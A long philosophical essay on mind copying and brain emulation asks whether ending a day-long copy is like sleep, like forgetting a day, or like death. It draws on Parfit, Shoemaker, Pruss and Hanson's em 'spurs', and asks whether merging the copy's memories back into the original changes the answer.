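# Merging a Copy's Memories Back into the Original: When Is a Copy's Ending Like Sleep?

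## What can happen to a copy's day when the copy ends

Mind copying is a hypothetical way to make a second mind with all the memories, habits and plans of the first. Philosophers use the idea to test theories of what keeps a person the same over time, and economists and novelists have asked what people would do with it. One obvious use is to make a copy in the morning, have it do a day's work, and end it in the evening. People disagree about whether that ending is a death, a lost day, or as harmless as falling asleep. Much of the disagreement concerns the copy's memories and whether anyone could merge them back into the original mind.

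Suppose a computer copies the mind of a historian called Ana at 8:00 on a Tuesday. Ana takes the day off and visits her sister, while the copy spends ten hours on a box of unsigned letters that Ana has been putting off for months. At about 15:00 the copy notices a turn of phrase that reveals who wrote them, and it decides to phone an archive the next morning to check. The copy ends at 18:00.

Nobody can do this yet. It would take a brain emulation, or "em", which is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. Both match a system's outputs, but a simulation can use any method that works, while an emulation has to reproduce, at some chosen level of detail, the internal causes of those outputs. The report gives the example of a language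 model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would draw on the stored trace of the memory, or report that it had none. Ana's copy has to be an emulation, since the question is what it really remembers. The case is simplest if Ana is an em too, so that she and her copy are the same kind of mind.

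Present-day brain models fall well short of a copy with memories to merge. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a software replica of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, walking and grooming itself in a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the replica lacks plasticity, the ability of connections between neurons to change with experience, so it cannot form memories that could be lost or merged when it ends. A Stanford initiative aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from data that scientists plan to collect over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether the project is feasible or useful.

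At 8:00 Ana and her copy match exactly. From then on, as the economist Robin Hanson puts it in *The Age of Em* (2016), the copy has "new diverging experiences". Divergence covers all the differences that build up after copying, not just memories. By evening the copy is tired, pleased with itself and a little better at reading one person's handwriting, while Ana has made up with her sister after an old quarrel. Both have changed since 8:00, so replacing Ana with the copy would preserve the memory of reading the letters but lose the memory of making up with her sister.

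### Three endings

The computer might delete the copy at 18:00. This is erasure, in which nothing the copy experienced or learned reaches the original. On Wednesday morning Ana knows that a copy worked for ten hours, because she arranged it, but she does not know who wrote the letters. She remembers her sister's kitchen but nothing of the box, and she has no plan to telephone anyone. The copy could have sent its findings to a colleague, so the work need not be lost. But if the colleague then calls Ana with the answer, something the copy learned has reached her, and the ending is no longer strictly an erasure.

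Alternatively, the copy could spend its last ten minutes writing Ana a report. When she reads it over breakfast, she learns who wrote the letters and how the copy worked it out, but she remembers only reading about it. She can picture the dull morning and the jolt at 15:00 only as she can picture a friend's day. The report also gives her the copy's reasons for telephoning the archive. She may well agree with them, but she has to form her own intention to call.

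A case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) helps to distinguish a memory from a report, even a long and vivid one. A climber hears his companion shout just before he falls and loses consciousness. The companion later tells him what the shout was, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing it. Parfit denies that this is a memory of the shout, because it comes from what the climber was told and he would not have it otherwise. For a real memory, what someone seems to remember must depend in the right way on the experience itself. If Ana reread the copy's message until she seemed to see the handwriting, she would be in the climber's position, except that she never saw the handwriting.

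A merge changes Ana herself, so that she remembers the copy's ten hours from the inside, alongside her own. The clay golems in David Brin's novel *Kiln People* hope their single day will end this way. The merged mind that wakes on Wednesday knows who wrote the letters the way people know what they worked out yesterday, and it remembers deciding to telephone the archive. It has two memories of 15:00, one of bending over a page and one of washing lettuce at her sister's sink.

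It is less clear whether the merged mind still *intends* to telephone. Remembering a decision is different from still intending to act on it, so this depends on what the merge carries over besides memories. The two sets of plans may also conflict, for example if Ana promised her sister to be on the road by nine and the copy meant to ring the archive at nine.

### Waking after sleep and waking after a forgotten day

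Saying that the copy "just goes to sleep" at 18:00 can mean either of two things. The sleep comparison is the claim that the copy's ending is like falling asleep and waking up remembering the day before and carrying on with its plans. The forgetting comparison is the claim that the ending is, for the copy, like living through a day that one will not remember. This is much less reassuring, because although someone still wakes after such a day, perhaps in the same bed and in the same good health, they do not remember it.

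In *Partial amnesia and fission*, Pruss (2020) describes Bob, who starts drinking at 9 pm, makes a fool of himself at 11 and passes out at midnight. He wakes at 9 am with no memory of anything after 10 pm. Nobody doubts that he is the same man who made a fool of himself, yet a diagram of his memories would fork. One branch runs from 9 pm through the embarrassing part and ends at midnight. The other runs from 9 pm until 10 pm and then jumps to the morning. Ana's Tuesday has the same shape under erasure, with one branch that runs through the letters and ends at 18:00, and another that runs through the visit and into Wednesday.

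Bob's branches come one after the other, while Ana's run side by side. Pruss doubts that this difference in timing can matter much. He imagines a time machine that carries the unconscious Bob back to midnight and drops him into bed, so that he is asleep while he is still drinking elsewhere. Pruss thinks it would be odd to conclude that the machine had killed Bob or that there had been two men all along. He offers this as a problem for theories that define a person by memory, and a defender could reply that time-machine cases are unreliable evidence. Still, the example makes it harder to dismiss the forgetting comparison merely because Ana was awake while the copy worked.

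A harder problem is that the comparisons come out differently for Ana and for the copy. If the copy's day is erased, Bob wakes with a hole in his night, whereas Ana can account for every hour of her Tuesday. If she had forgotten making the copy, she would notice nothing missing. The copy is the one who resembles Bob. At 17:59 it can think what Bob might have thought at 11 pm, that nobody is going to wake up remembering this. But Bob can add that he will at least wake up. People dispute whether the copy can add the same, because whoever wakes on Wednesday spent Tuesday at her sister's.

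A report helps the copy about as much as pen and paper would have helped Bob. A merge helps more, since someone will wake up remembering the letters from the inside, as people do after sleep. For Ana, though, a merge is stranger than sleep, because she goes to bed with one day's memories and wakes up with two days' worth. Which ending resembles sleep, which resembles forgetting, and does the resemblance hold for Ana, for the copy, or for both?

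### Continuity, and memories of someone else's day

Two pieces of vocabulary from the philosophy of personal identity make that question easier to handle.

The first is psychological continuity. Parfit builds it from direct connections between a person at one time and a person at another, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or desire. He calls the connectedness strong when the connections over a day number at least half of what is normal for nearly everybody. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. The chain is needed because people forget. A woman of fifty may remember almost nothing of a given week when she was thirty, but she is linked to that week through all the days between.

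At 18:00, the copy is as continuous with Ana at 8:00 as anyone is with herself that morning. Whether it is also continuous with the Ana who wakes on Wednesday depends on which chains of memory count. Parfit, writing about an evening that a sleeping pill would make him forget, counted himself continuous with his past self but not with his future self. Pruss considers a more generous rule on behalf of memory theories, under which memory links run in both directions. Under that rule, the erased copy is connected to the Ana who wakes, because the chain runs back from 18:00 to 8:00 and then forward through Ana's own day. The two accounts agree on the facts and differ only on whether a chain can change direction. A copy wondering about its prospects might reasonably care less about being connected to Wednesday through that morning than about whether anything of its afternoon will last until then.

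Continuity is also not enough to make two people the same person under the psychological criterion of identity that Parfit sets out. The continuity must have the right kind of cause and must not branch, and Ana's branches at 8:00. But Parfit argues that identity is not what matters in survival, so a failure of identity does not by itself show that the copy has lost anything worth having.

The other term is quasi-memory, which the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced in *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970). Ordinarily, a person can remember only events they witnessed. Shoemaker weakened this condition so that a quasi-memory requires only that someone, not necessarily the same person, was aware of the event at the time. A stricter version, which fits a merge, also requires the present state to come from that past awareness through the right sort of causal chain. Ordinary memories are then quasi-memories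 of one's own past. Shoemaker also distinguished quasi-remembering an action from the outside, as an onlooker saw it, from quasi-remembering it from the inside, as the person doing it experienced it. A merge gives Ana quasi-memories from the inside.

If people can by definition remember only their own experiences, then a theory that uses memory to explain what makes someone the same person is circular. *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* gives this as philosophers' usual reason for switching to the wider term, quasi-memory. The term is useful in Ana's case because someone can say that she quasi-remembers reading the letters without first settling the disputed question of whether she was the one who read them. In general, a quasi-memory of doing something justifies concluding that somebody did it, but who did it is a further question (Roache 2006, *A defence of quasi-memory*).

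Parfit illustrates this with Jane, who agrees to have surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. She then seems to remember Venice, where she has never been. She can tell that some memories are Paul's, as when she seems to remember shaving a beard and seeing his face in the mirror. She may never find out whether others are his, such as a tune she seems to have heard. Unlike Jane, the merged Ana could not use a face in the mirror to tell whose memory it was, because she would see her own face in both sets of memories. She would have to sort her memories of Tuesday by working out where the original and the copy had each been.

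Memories also may not survive the move intact. *Further thoughts on memory*, a reply to critics, describes and rejects Marya Schechtman's view that a memory gets part of its content from the mind around it, so that transplanting it into an alien psychology must lose something. Even if Schechtman is right, the loss should be small for Ana, whose psychology differs from the copy's by ten hours.

Shoemaker compared the joining of two streams of memory to the joining of rivers. Two people might coalesce into one who quasi-remembers both their lives, like a river formed from two forks of equal width. Or a person might gain a few memories from someone else, like a river joined by a small tributary; his fanciful example is a blood transfusion that carries over some of the donor's memories. He thinks the recipient of the transfusion remains who she was, and the donor is still the one who did the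 things remembered. A merge after one day looks like the tributary, because it adds ten hours of memories to several decades of them. Merging a copy that had lived apart from Ana for thirty years would be closer to the fork.

People hold roughly three views on cases like Ana's. One is that erasing the copy is no worse than forgetting a day. Hanson expects ems to think this way about their "spurs", the copies they make for a short task and then end or retire. Another is that the copy's ending is like sleep only if its memories go back into the original. The third is that the copy does not survive even if its memories are merged, because the person who then remembers its day is somebody else.

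## The view that erasing a copy is no worse than forgetting a day

### Parfit's branch line and his sleeping pill

The argument that a copy does not need a merge starts from Parfit's Branch-Line Case in *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit imagines a scanner that records every cell of his body and beams the blueprint to Mars, where another machine builds an exact Replica of him out of new matter. Older scanners destroyed the traveller's body, but this one leaves him alive on Earth. He talks to his Replica, then learns that he is about to die of a heart attack. The man on Earth is on a short side branch of Parfit's life, while the Replica will live for another forty years.

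In *A Response*, a reply to the philosopher Grant Gillett, Parfit argues that destruction followed by replication is about as good as ordinary survival. He has the Replica tell the dying man not to worry, because it will look after his children and write the book he has planned, and his friends may never notice the difference. Most people would take little comfort from this. The Replica feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself, and it will feel nothing during his heart attack. It is natural to conclude that the man's prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death, but Parfit rejects this conclusion.

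On Ana's Tuesday, the copy ends and Ana goes on, while in Parfit's story the original man, on Earth, dies and his copy lives. But Parfit's argument does not depend on who came first. Ana's copy at 18:00 and the man on Earth will each soon be outlived by someone who shares their whole past up to the branching but will never remember their last hours.

To make his claim easier to accept, Parfit describes his own experience of taking a sleeping pill that causes retrograde amnesia, a loss of memory for things that have already happened. A person who takes one may stay awake for an hour and wake the next morning with no memory of the second half of that hour. Parfit writes that during that half hour he is on a "psychological branch-line" that will end when he falls asleep. Yet people do not find taking such a pill terrifying. *Personal identity and division* (Speaks, 2018) suggests that it would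 be only a little better to wake up remembering the half hour.

Applied to a copy, the argument runs like this:

1. During the lost half hour, the person who took the pill is psychologically continuous with their past but not with whoever wakes up in the morning.
2. Falling asleep at the end of that half hour is only a little worse than falling asleep on an ordinary night.
3. A copy facing erasure is related to the original psychologically as the pill-taker is to the person who wakes. They share a life up to a certain moment, and the survivor remembers nothing of the branch after it.
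4. What matters in survival is the psychological relation. It makes no further difference whether the survivor is strictly the same person or has the same brain.
5. So erasure is only a little worse for the copy than falling asleep on an ordinary night.

The argument does not claim that the copy is continuous with the Ana who wakes on Wednesday. The rule that lets memory links run in both directions would make them continuous, but Parfit (1993), replying to Brueckner, repeats that psychological continuity is transitive in only one direction in time. He argues that the copy can lack this continuity without facing anything terrible, because he himself lacked it on the nights when he took the pill.

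Premise 2 is about half an hour, and it gets weaker as the branch gets longer. Moore and Gottlieb's course notes, *Never forget where you came from*, stress that Parfit's psychological relation comes in degrees, unlike identity, which holds completely or not at all. A half hour before bed usually contains little that anyone would miss. Ana's copy would lose ten hours, including the moment it worked out who wrote the letters. If a copy had lived apart from her for ten years, the right comparison would be forgetting ten years, which few people would call a small loss.

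Premise 3 does not account for one difference between the cases, which is that the copy and Ana are alive at the same time, while the pill-taker and the person who wakes are not. Speaks doubts that this overlap matters much. In another of Parfit's cases, someone divides his mind for ten minutes during an exam, and Speaks notes that people do not find this terrifying either. But the exam-taker expects to reunite the two halves, which gives him a reason for calm that an erased copy lacks.

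Premise 4 is the boldest, and Parfit's main support for it is an argument about division. Suppose that surgeons can save a patient only by transplanting one or both halves of the brain into new bodies, and that each transplant has a 0.6 chance of success. If both work, two people wake up with an equal claim to be the patient. Parfit thinks the patient cannot be both and that nothing could make the patient one rather than the other, so strictly speaking the patient does not survive. Speaks considers a patient who cares only about strict identity. With two operations, this patient survives only if exactly one succeeds, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48. A single operation gives a 0.6 chance, so the patient should refuse the second. But almost anyone would ask for both, which gives a 0.84 chance that at least one person wakes up with the patient's memories and character. If that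 choice makes sense, strict identity is not what the patient should care about.

In Speaks's outline, Parfit argues that people single out the brain from the rest of the body only because it carries their psychology. If something else carried the same psychology just as well, the brain would not be worth caring about for its own sake. It also would not matter whether the carrier was normal or reliable, since a patient who recovers after an operation that rarely works is no worse off than one who recovers after an operation that usually works. Parfit concludes that psychological continuity matters whatever its cause.

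### The letter under the razor

Parfit admits that taking the pill has a drawback. Suppose he solves a worrying practical problem during the half hour he will forget, and firmly decides what to do. Normally the decision would be enough, but now he has to write himself a letter and leave it where he is bound to notice it in the morning. He once found such a letter under his razor and had no memory of writing it. He concedes that in some respects his relation to himself tomorrow is "like a relation to another person".

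Like Parfit's letter, a report could pass on the reasons for the copy's decision to phone the archive, but not the intention itself. Both readers are likely to be persuaded, since they share the writer's habits of thought.

Parfit can reply that this concession matters little, because someone who takes the pill is right not to be afraid even though his tie to tomorrow is nearly as loose as a tie to somebody else. But people may be calm about the pill because they feel certain they will be the ones who wake up, a reason Parfit rejects. If so, their calm gives the copy no reason to be calm, because whether it will wake up on Wednesday is in dispute. Premise 2 would still be true, but it would be true because identity matters, which contradicts premise 4.

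In *A Response*, Parfit says that in the dying man's place he would find his own view hard to believe, and that it would be far easier to think that what matters is that soon nobody alive will be him. He adds that if having a Replica take over is as good as ordinary survival, then ordinary survival is no better than having a Replica take over. He thinks no deep further fact ties anyone, copy or not, to the person who wakes up in their bed, though people believe one does. If he is right, erasing a copy is no worse than forgetting a day, but partly because an ordinary night's sleep is less reassuring than people suppose.

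Parfit reports that going over the arguments stuns his concern about his own future for a while, but the old belief returns when he forgets them. He distinguishes this direct concern, such as the dread of pain and death, from derivative concern, such as wanting to stay alive to protect one's family. Ana's copy has little need for derivative concern, because Ana will go on caring for their sister and, with a report, can finish the work on the letters. If the copy is still afraid at 17:59, Parfit's argument has to relieve the dread itself.

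### Spurs and the forgotten party

Hanson makes the same comparison in his economic study of a society of ems, where he expects spurs to do most of the work. A spur is a copy that works for a day at most, and many spur tasks take about one subjective hour. According to Hanson, ems see a spur as "a part of them they choose not to remember" and do not regard its ending as death.

Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. Much of their appeal is that they can end before they need rest. Scott Alexander gives an example in his 2016 Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*. A hospital lets an em surgeon have one good night's sleep and then copies it. The copy operates until it gets tired, finishes its current surgery and ends. A fresh copy of the same rested surgeon takes the next patient, so the hospital pays for only one night's sleep.

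The drawback is that spurs give up the chance to learn from their tasks. If one copy of the surgeon discovers a better way to close a wound, the next copy starts without it. Hanson thinks that ems will often accept this. He told an interviewer in Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that people have never been able to do a task without also learning from it, whereas ems could decide which experiences were worth the extra cost of keeping. One example in the interview is an errand to the motor vehicle office, which an em would gain nothing by remembering.

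Merging would avoid this trade-off, but Hanson's scenario rules it out. He assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when the first ems arrive, so nobody will be able to usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. People can switch ems on and off, copy them, erase them and change their speed, but can do little else to them. Adding one copy's day to a brain that has already changed during a different day would be far more than a tweak. A reader commenting on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, also concludes that the scenario rules out merging, and another wishes the book had said more about it. Hanson's ems therefore choose between erasing a spur, retiring it and paying to keep it running. Even if his prediction is right, they might not choose erasure if they could merge.

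The closest substitute for merging in the interview is choosing one spur to continue. A plumber makes a hundred spurs in the morning, and that evening the one that had the most constructive day carries on as the plumber while the other ninety-nine retire. This keeps everything that one spur learned that day without combining the memories of two.

Hanson's essay "Is Forgotten Party Death?" compares a spur's ending to the end of a party that a guest, having taken a drug, will not remember. The guest knows this and may still have a good time, and hardly anyone would say that the guest dies when the party ends. A commenter at Overcoming Bias objects that no ordinary drug does what copying does. If one did, a guest who was halfway through a sentence when the drug took effect would finish that sentence when it wore off. The drug would have to keep a complete copy of the guest's earlier brain state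 in the skull while the brain carried on without it, so the commenter complains that the supposed drug is really a spur under another name. Real drunkenness changes the brain that wakes up the next day, even if the drinker remembers nothing, but an erased spur leaves the original unchanged.

Hanson could reply that leftovers like a headache are too slight to make the difference between losing an evening and dying. If a drunk guest survives a party with a headache and no memories, it would be odd if a drug that erased the memories without causing a headache killed the guest. But the commenter worries less about the headache than about where the next morning's brain comes from. The guest's brain comes from the one that was at the party, while Ana's brain on Wednesday does not come from the copy's.

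### What ems would believe, and whether they would be right

Hanson argues that ems will accept the forgetting comparison because of how employers select them. People who do not mind making a copy that ends after an hour will volunteer for short tasks, so employers will copy them far more often than people who refuse, and their copies will come to make up most of the population. Only a few very productive people need to hold this attitude at first, since Hanson expects about a thousand human originals to supply the ems who earn most of the wages. Alexander adds that for this purpose it is "almost irrelevant" whether the attitude is correct. *[SEQ RERUN] When Life is Cheap, Death is Cheap* summarises a November 2008 argument that ems would probably adapt to cheap death, since human cultures have adapted even to genocide.

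A commenter at Overcoming Bias points out that selection might produce the same behaviour in ems that still think of a spur's ending as death, by making them willing to die, much as honeybees and ants die for their colonies. An employer would see no difference, since both kinds of em would volunteer and finish the job. Selection is therefore better evidence of how ems will behave than of whether they will think of a spur's ending as death.

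It is even weaker evidence that they would be right. Hanson says in the interview that he is describing what is likely to happen, not recommending the em world. In the book he sets aside the question "Is it me?" to study social consequences. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), complains that Hanson does not really set the philosophy aside, because he tacitly assumes that ems are as human as anyone else. Caplan's complaint is not mainly about spurs, but the comparison with forgetting depends on the assumption he objects to, since a program with no experiences would have no experience of the day to forget.

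In a passage that Moore and Gottlieb quote, Parfit says that animals without special concern for their own future would be more likely to die before passing on their genes. He thinks this evolutionary explanation leaves open whether the concern is justified, but rules out arguing that it must be justified because everyone has it, since everyone would have it either way. The same reasoning applies to Hanson's ems. If employers copy only those who are calm about ending, the calm of a trillion ems is not evidence that ending is harmless. But the reasoning also weakens the case of present-day readers who are sure that erasing a spur is killing, because evolution would have given them a horror of ending whether or not it made sense for copies.

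Hanson has also noticed that many of those readers are indignant when he says that a spur lasts for a short time and is then erased, but that much of the objection goes away if he says instead that the spur will retire to a slower speed. A retired spur's memories do not reach the original either, so in that respect the two endings are equally bad for the original. These readers seem to be troubled that the spur stops. Hanson thinks they are too easily reassured, since ems would resent a slow retirement as a loss of status. Still, their reaction is evidence against the idea that people already see erasure as a form of forgetting.

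### Who is going to forget?

Before the copying on Tuesday, Ana can look ahead to the day with the letters and say, "I will forget this." She is deciding what to keep, much like someone who takes Parfit's pill. The copy can say the same words at 17:59, but their meaning is less clear. On Wednesday Ana will not have forgotten the letters in the usual sense, because she never read them. The copy did read them, but unless the copy is Ana, it will not be there on Wednesday to have forgotten them. A commenter at Overcoming Bias raises this objection about an em who wonders whether it wants to remember a task, asking, "Who is that 'I' asking the question?" The commenter argues that demanding work needs a whole person, who will think about their own place in the world. When the task is over, that person has to choose between a life of discovery and nothing, and it is hard to see why they would choose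 nothing.

Another commenter replies that an em would use "I" for the whole branching self. On this view, no self ends when a copy is erased, and one branch stops diverging. The copy's sentence is then true, since the em goes on and will not remember the afternoon. But a soldier can truthfully say "we will win" and die in the battle, and his death is no less bad for him because the sentence was true. The copy can likewise use "I" in the wider sense and still wonder what will happen to the one looking at the letters now.

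The same commenter imagines social norms that make it taboo for a copy to claim a separate life just because it has diverged, and expects some copies to break them. If ending felt like forgetting to a copy, there would be little need for such a taboo. It would be needed for copies who changed their minds during the day. Ana's copy remembers agreeing at 7:59 to end at 18:00, but it agreed before it had discovered anything it wanted to follow up.

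Parfit would give up looking for the right "I". He thinks that once someone knows all the physical and psychological connections, there may be no further fact about whether a future person is them. The copy could say, "Someone with all my memories up to this morning will wake up tomorrow, and she will not remember this afternoon." If Parfit is right, that sentence leaves out nothing that matters, and the copy can compare it with what Parfit could say during his own lost half hour. This reply works for anyone who accepts premise 4, but others will think the sentence leaves out whether the copy will wake up.

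### Sam's two afternoons

In an earlier blog post, from 2015, Pruss compares amnesia with copying by describing two versions of an afternoon in the life of a man called Sam. In one, an injury at 4 pm permanently erases Sam's memories of everything since 2 pm. At 5 pm he remembers 1 pm but not 3 pm, and it seems obvious that he is the same man at all three times. In the other, a machine copies Sam's memories at 2 pm into a spare brain called Bissam, which immediately travels forward in time to 4 pm. At 4 pm someone kills Sam. Once again, there is someone at 5 pm who remembers 1 pm but not 3 pm.

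The time travel keeps Bissam from having an afternoon of his own, so the pattern of memories is the same in both versions. But most people would say Sam lost two hours in the first version and his life in the second. If they are right, forgetting must be tolerable for some reason besides the pattern of memories, and that reason may not apply to a copy.

Pruss himself argues against a narrower view, which combines the claim that memory makes someone the same person over time with the claim that a person whose memories branch is destroyed. He argues that anyone who holds both claims should say that the injury killed Sam, because Sam's memories branch in that version too. They should also say that people die on any night when they forget their dreams, because the dreamer keeps memories and skills from the person who went to bed, but the person who wakes up remembers nothing of the dreamer. Pruss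 thinks giving up the second claim does not help much, because the best alternative is that there were two people even before the branching, which he thinks leads to absurdities.

Someone who thinks erasure is no worse than forgetting can accept that the two afternoons match and draw the opposite conclusion, that being killed at 4 pm is little worse for Sam than the injury would have been. Forgotten dreams help their case, since they would make branch lines an everyday event that nobody minds. But this conclusion is hard to accept when Sam did not agree to be killed. It is easier to accept for Hanson's spurs, who are willing. Their consent explains why ending a spur may not wrong it, but not whether the spur loses anything by ending.

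The afternoons also differ in a way that the pattern of memories does not show. In the first version, Sam at 3 pm has a temper, friendships and perhaps some French, and all of these continue in the same brain into the evening. Parfit's list of psychological connections includes lasting beliefs and desires as well as memories, so the injured Sam keeps many connections between 3 pm and 5 pm. The same is true of Parfit after he takes his sleeping pill, so he may have conceded too much when he said that he was not continuous with the man who would wake up. If he did, the pill-taker is better placed than the copy, and premise 3 is false as it stands.

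Parfit could answer that Bissam has the same temper and the same French, and that how he got them does not matter. In the Branch-Line Case, Parfit does count the dying man as connected to his Replica by character and memory, although both men got these from the man who walked into the scanner. Accepting this means accepting that a shared source connects people as well as direct inheritance does. If Sam had decided at 3 pm to forgive his brother, however, the injury might have erased his memory of the decision but left his anger a little weaker, whereas nothing he felt or decided after 2 pm could have affected Bissam.

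## The view that only merging makes a copy's ending like sleep

On one view, only merging makes a copy's ending like falling asleep, because the merged mind would inherit what the copy felt and decided. Bissam, by contrast, got nothing from Sam's last two hours.

This view holds that merging is enough to make a copy's ending like sleep, and that nothing short of merging is enough. AgentME, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, makes the first claim, arguing that if copy and original merge after a task into one self that comes equally from both and has both their memories, the copy "should have no fear of death". But the same comment rejects the second claim, which therefore needs support from elsewhere.

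### What reaches Wednesday

Suppose the copy finds out who wrote the letters, decides to phone the archive, and also grows fond of the writer over the day. The table shows what happens to each of these links by Wednesday morning if the merge carries over all of them.

| Link | Erasure | Report | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of reading the letters | Nobody has it | Ana remembers reading about it | The merged mind remembers it from the inside |
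| Intention to phone the archive | It ends at 18:00 | Ana has to form her own | The merged mind wakes up meaning to phone |
| Belief about who wrote the letters | It ends at 18:00 | Ana accepts it if the copy's reasons convince her | The merged mind holds it and remembers finding the evidence |
| Fondness for the writer | It ends at 18:00 | Ana knows that the copy felt it | The merged mind feels it |

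The merge column also roughly describes what happens to a person over an ordinary night's sleep. A report comes closest to merging in the case of belief. Ana has the same training as the copy, so she may be just as sure once she has checked the phrase that gave the writer away. A report falls furthest short of merging in the case of fondness, since nobody grows fond of a stranger by reading that somebody else did.

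*Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) points out that people cannot get someone else to do something just by intending it. But a patient whose brain is about to divide can form an intention that one of the resulting people will carry out directly. Parfit calls this a quasi-intention, on the model of quasi-memory. Likewise, a copy that expects a merge only has to decide what to do, while a copy that can only leave a report has to persuade the original to do it.

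The merge need not be perfect, since people also forget most of a day's details overnight. Parfit's test for strong connectedness requires half the normal number of connections, but Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, repeats an objection that there is nothing special about half. He thinks an account of what matters should allow for degrees. If so, a merge resembles sleep to the extent that it restores what would have survived a night's sleep.

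Some people will care about only some of what the table lists. Karnofsky writes in *What counts as death?* that his future selves matter to him mainly because they carry on his relationships and projects. By that standard, the copy loses little even without a merge, because Ana carries on nearly everything it cared about, and it may be able to pass on the telephone call in a report. The merge would matter more to a copy that had spent a year away and made friends of its own.

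### One exam, two calculations

Parfit describes a case in which reuniting a divided mind seems harmless. Surgeons have treated epilepsy by cutting the connection between the brain's two hemispheres, which appears to leave one patient with two separate streams of consciousness. Parfit imagines being able to disconnect and reconnect his own hemispheres at will. Near the end of a maths exam, he sees two ways to tackle the last problem, so he divides his mind and works on one calculation with each half.

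Each stream seems to carry on from the undivided mind without a break, except that it loses half the visual field and can no longer feel or move half the body. The stream that controls the right hand can see the left hand writing but has no access to the thoughts behind it, and may wonder how the other calculation is going. When the streams reunite, the man will suddenly seem to remember having just worked through both calculations, each without any awareness of the other. In the later version in *Reasons and Persons*, which Speaks quotes, he is taking a physics exam. With fifteen minutes left, he divides his mind for ten, leaving five to write out the better answer.

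Neither stream has a reason to fear the reunion. The man writing a moment later will remember each stream's working, know what was supposed to come next and still want to pass the exam. If one of the calculations is useless, he will leave it out, but he will remember it as a mistake he made, so the stream that did it loses only its work. A copy that spent ten hours on the letters and found nothing could be equally calm about a merge.

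Suppose instead that the right-handed stream knew the man would forget its ten minutes and keep only the other calculation. He would still finish the exam, but this stream would be in the position of someone who has taken Parfit's sleeping pill. The reunion therefore makes the difference, as defenders of merging claim.

However, the exam is an easy case in at least three ways. First, the man has a single body. Parfit names this as one of two features that make people see a single person in the story; the other is that the mind soon reunites. In reading questions for students, Dorr (2006) picks out Parfit's further claim that even non-Reductionists, who think that being the same person is something beyond physical and mental connections, should see only one person there. They might not say the same about Ana, who was at her sister's all day, whereas neither half of the exam-taker could have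 left the room without the other. Still, each stream looks forward to remembering both calculations, and that would be just as welcome if the two had worked in separate rooms.

The split is also short. Parfit says that if the halves stayed apart for good and developed differently, there would be less and less point in speaking of one person. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), the roboticist Moravec thinks that ending one of two copies immediately loses nothing and that ending it after a short while loses little, but that anyone who does so after a year has murdered a unique human being. He compares deciding where to draw the line to deciding when a fetus becomes a person. This is awkward for defenders of merging, because the longer a copy has lived apart, the more a merge would save, but the less waking up afterward would resemble waking from ordinary sleep.

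Finally, the reunion is complete because no memory has to move. Each hemisphere keeps its own record of the ten minutes, and reconnecting them gives the man access to both. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes the full joining of two minds as a split-brain operation in reverse, and mentions a similar case in nature. Several species of mammal can sleep with one hemisphere at a time, and the half that slept does not remember what happened meanwhile until both halves have been awake together. No part of Ana's brain formed the copy's memories, so a machine would have to build them into it.

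### Why a shared morning may not be enough

A copy might hope to survive without the merge, because it already has so much in common with Ana. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that, on Parfit's own definitions, the relation that matters in survival holds between branches as well as within each one. If that is right, the copy survives in Ana with or without the merge.

An example from Gustafsson makes this hard to accept. Suppose that both transplants in Parfit's case of the divided brain work, and that the resulting people, Lefty and Righty, live for many years. Before the operation, the patient has reason to feel special concern for both, the kind people have for their own future but not for a friend's. But Lefty has no reason to feel it for Righty in old age, because they share only a past. Ana's copy is related to Wednesday's Ana in the same way, except that the copy won't live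 to old age itself.

Gustafsson notes that Parfit treats this exception as important. For Parfit, a branch that will soon end has what matters in its relation to the long-lived branch, but two long-lived branches lack it in relation to each other. Gustafsson finds this somewhat arbitrary. On Parfit's view, a copy with years ahead of it could gain a future in Ana by having its life cut short.

The alternative is to keep Parfit's rule that the links must run forward in time. Links from the copy at 18:00 then reach Wednesday after a merge but not after erasure. This is the best support for the claim that only a merge makes the copy's ending like sleep, but it faces an objection. Gustafsson imagines someone who swallowed a pill nearly an hour ago and now learns whether it was a fatal poison or one of Parfit's sleeping pills. The first would be terrible news and the second trivial. Yet if only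 forward links of memory count, they are equally bad, because in neither case will anyone remember this half hour.

A defender of merging can reply that the pill-taker, like the injured Sam, still has lasting beliefs and desires that link the evening to the morning. But if beliefs count as links, a report might be enough, since it can pass beliefs on. Gustafsson considers a similar case in which Lefty publishes a philosophical paper that persuades Righty of many of Lefty's deepest beliefs. He finds it implausible that this would give Lefty a reason to care about Righty's old age as his own.

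Gustafsson argues that to rule out such links, a psychological theory has to require that psychological links run through a brain that continues to exist. He himself prefers a theory based on continuity of experience. The requirement excludes the report, but it also seems to exclude the merge, because the copy's brain stops at 18:00 and only a transcription of its memories goes into Ana's. People who think a merge works need a condition that a merge meets and a published paper does not, and directness is a plausible candidate. The paper changes Righty's beliefs only if it persuades him, while a merged mind wakes up with the copy's decision already made, as people do after sleeping. Parfit's remarks on intention also suggest that directness matters. Proponents still need to argue why the route matters so much when both routes can lead to the same belief.

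AgentME argues against the merge with a case in which there are too many copies for anyone to keep all their memories. Before the merge, someone resets the copy's memory to the moment of the scan, which is much like a drunken blackout. The original already has every memory that remains, so merging the two produces nobody different from the original. AgentME concludes that the merge is then "superstitious fluff" and that ending the copy would do just as well. Another commenter, pavel_lishin, replies that this is easy to believe if you are not a copy about to expire.

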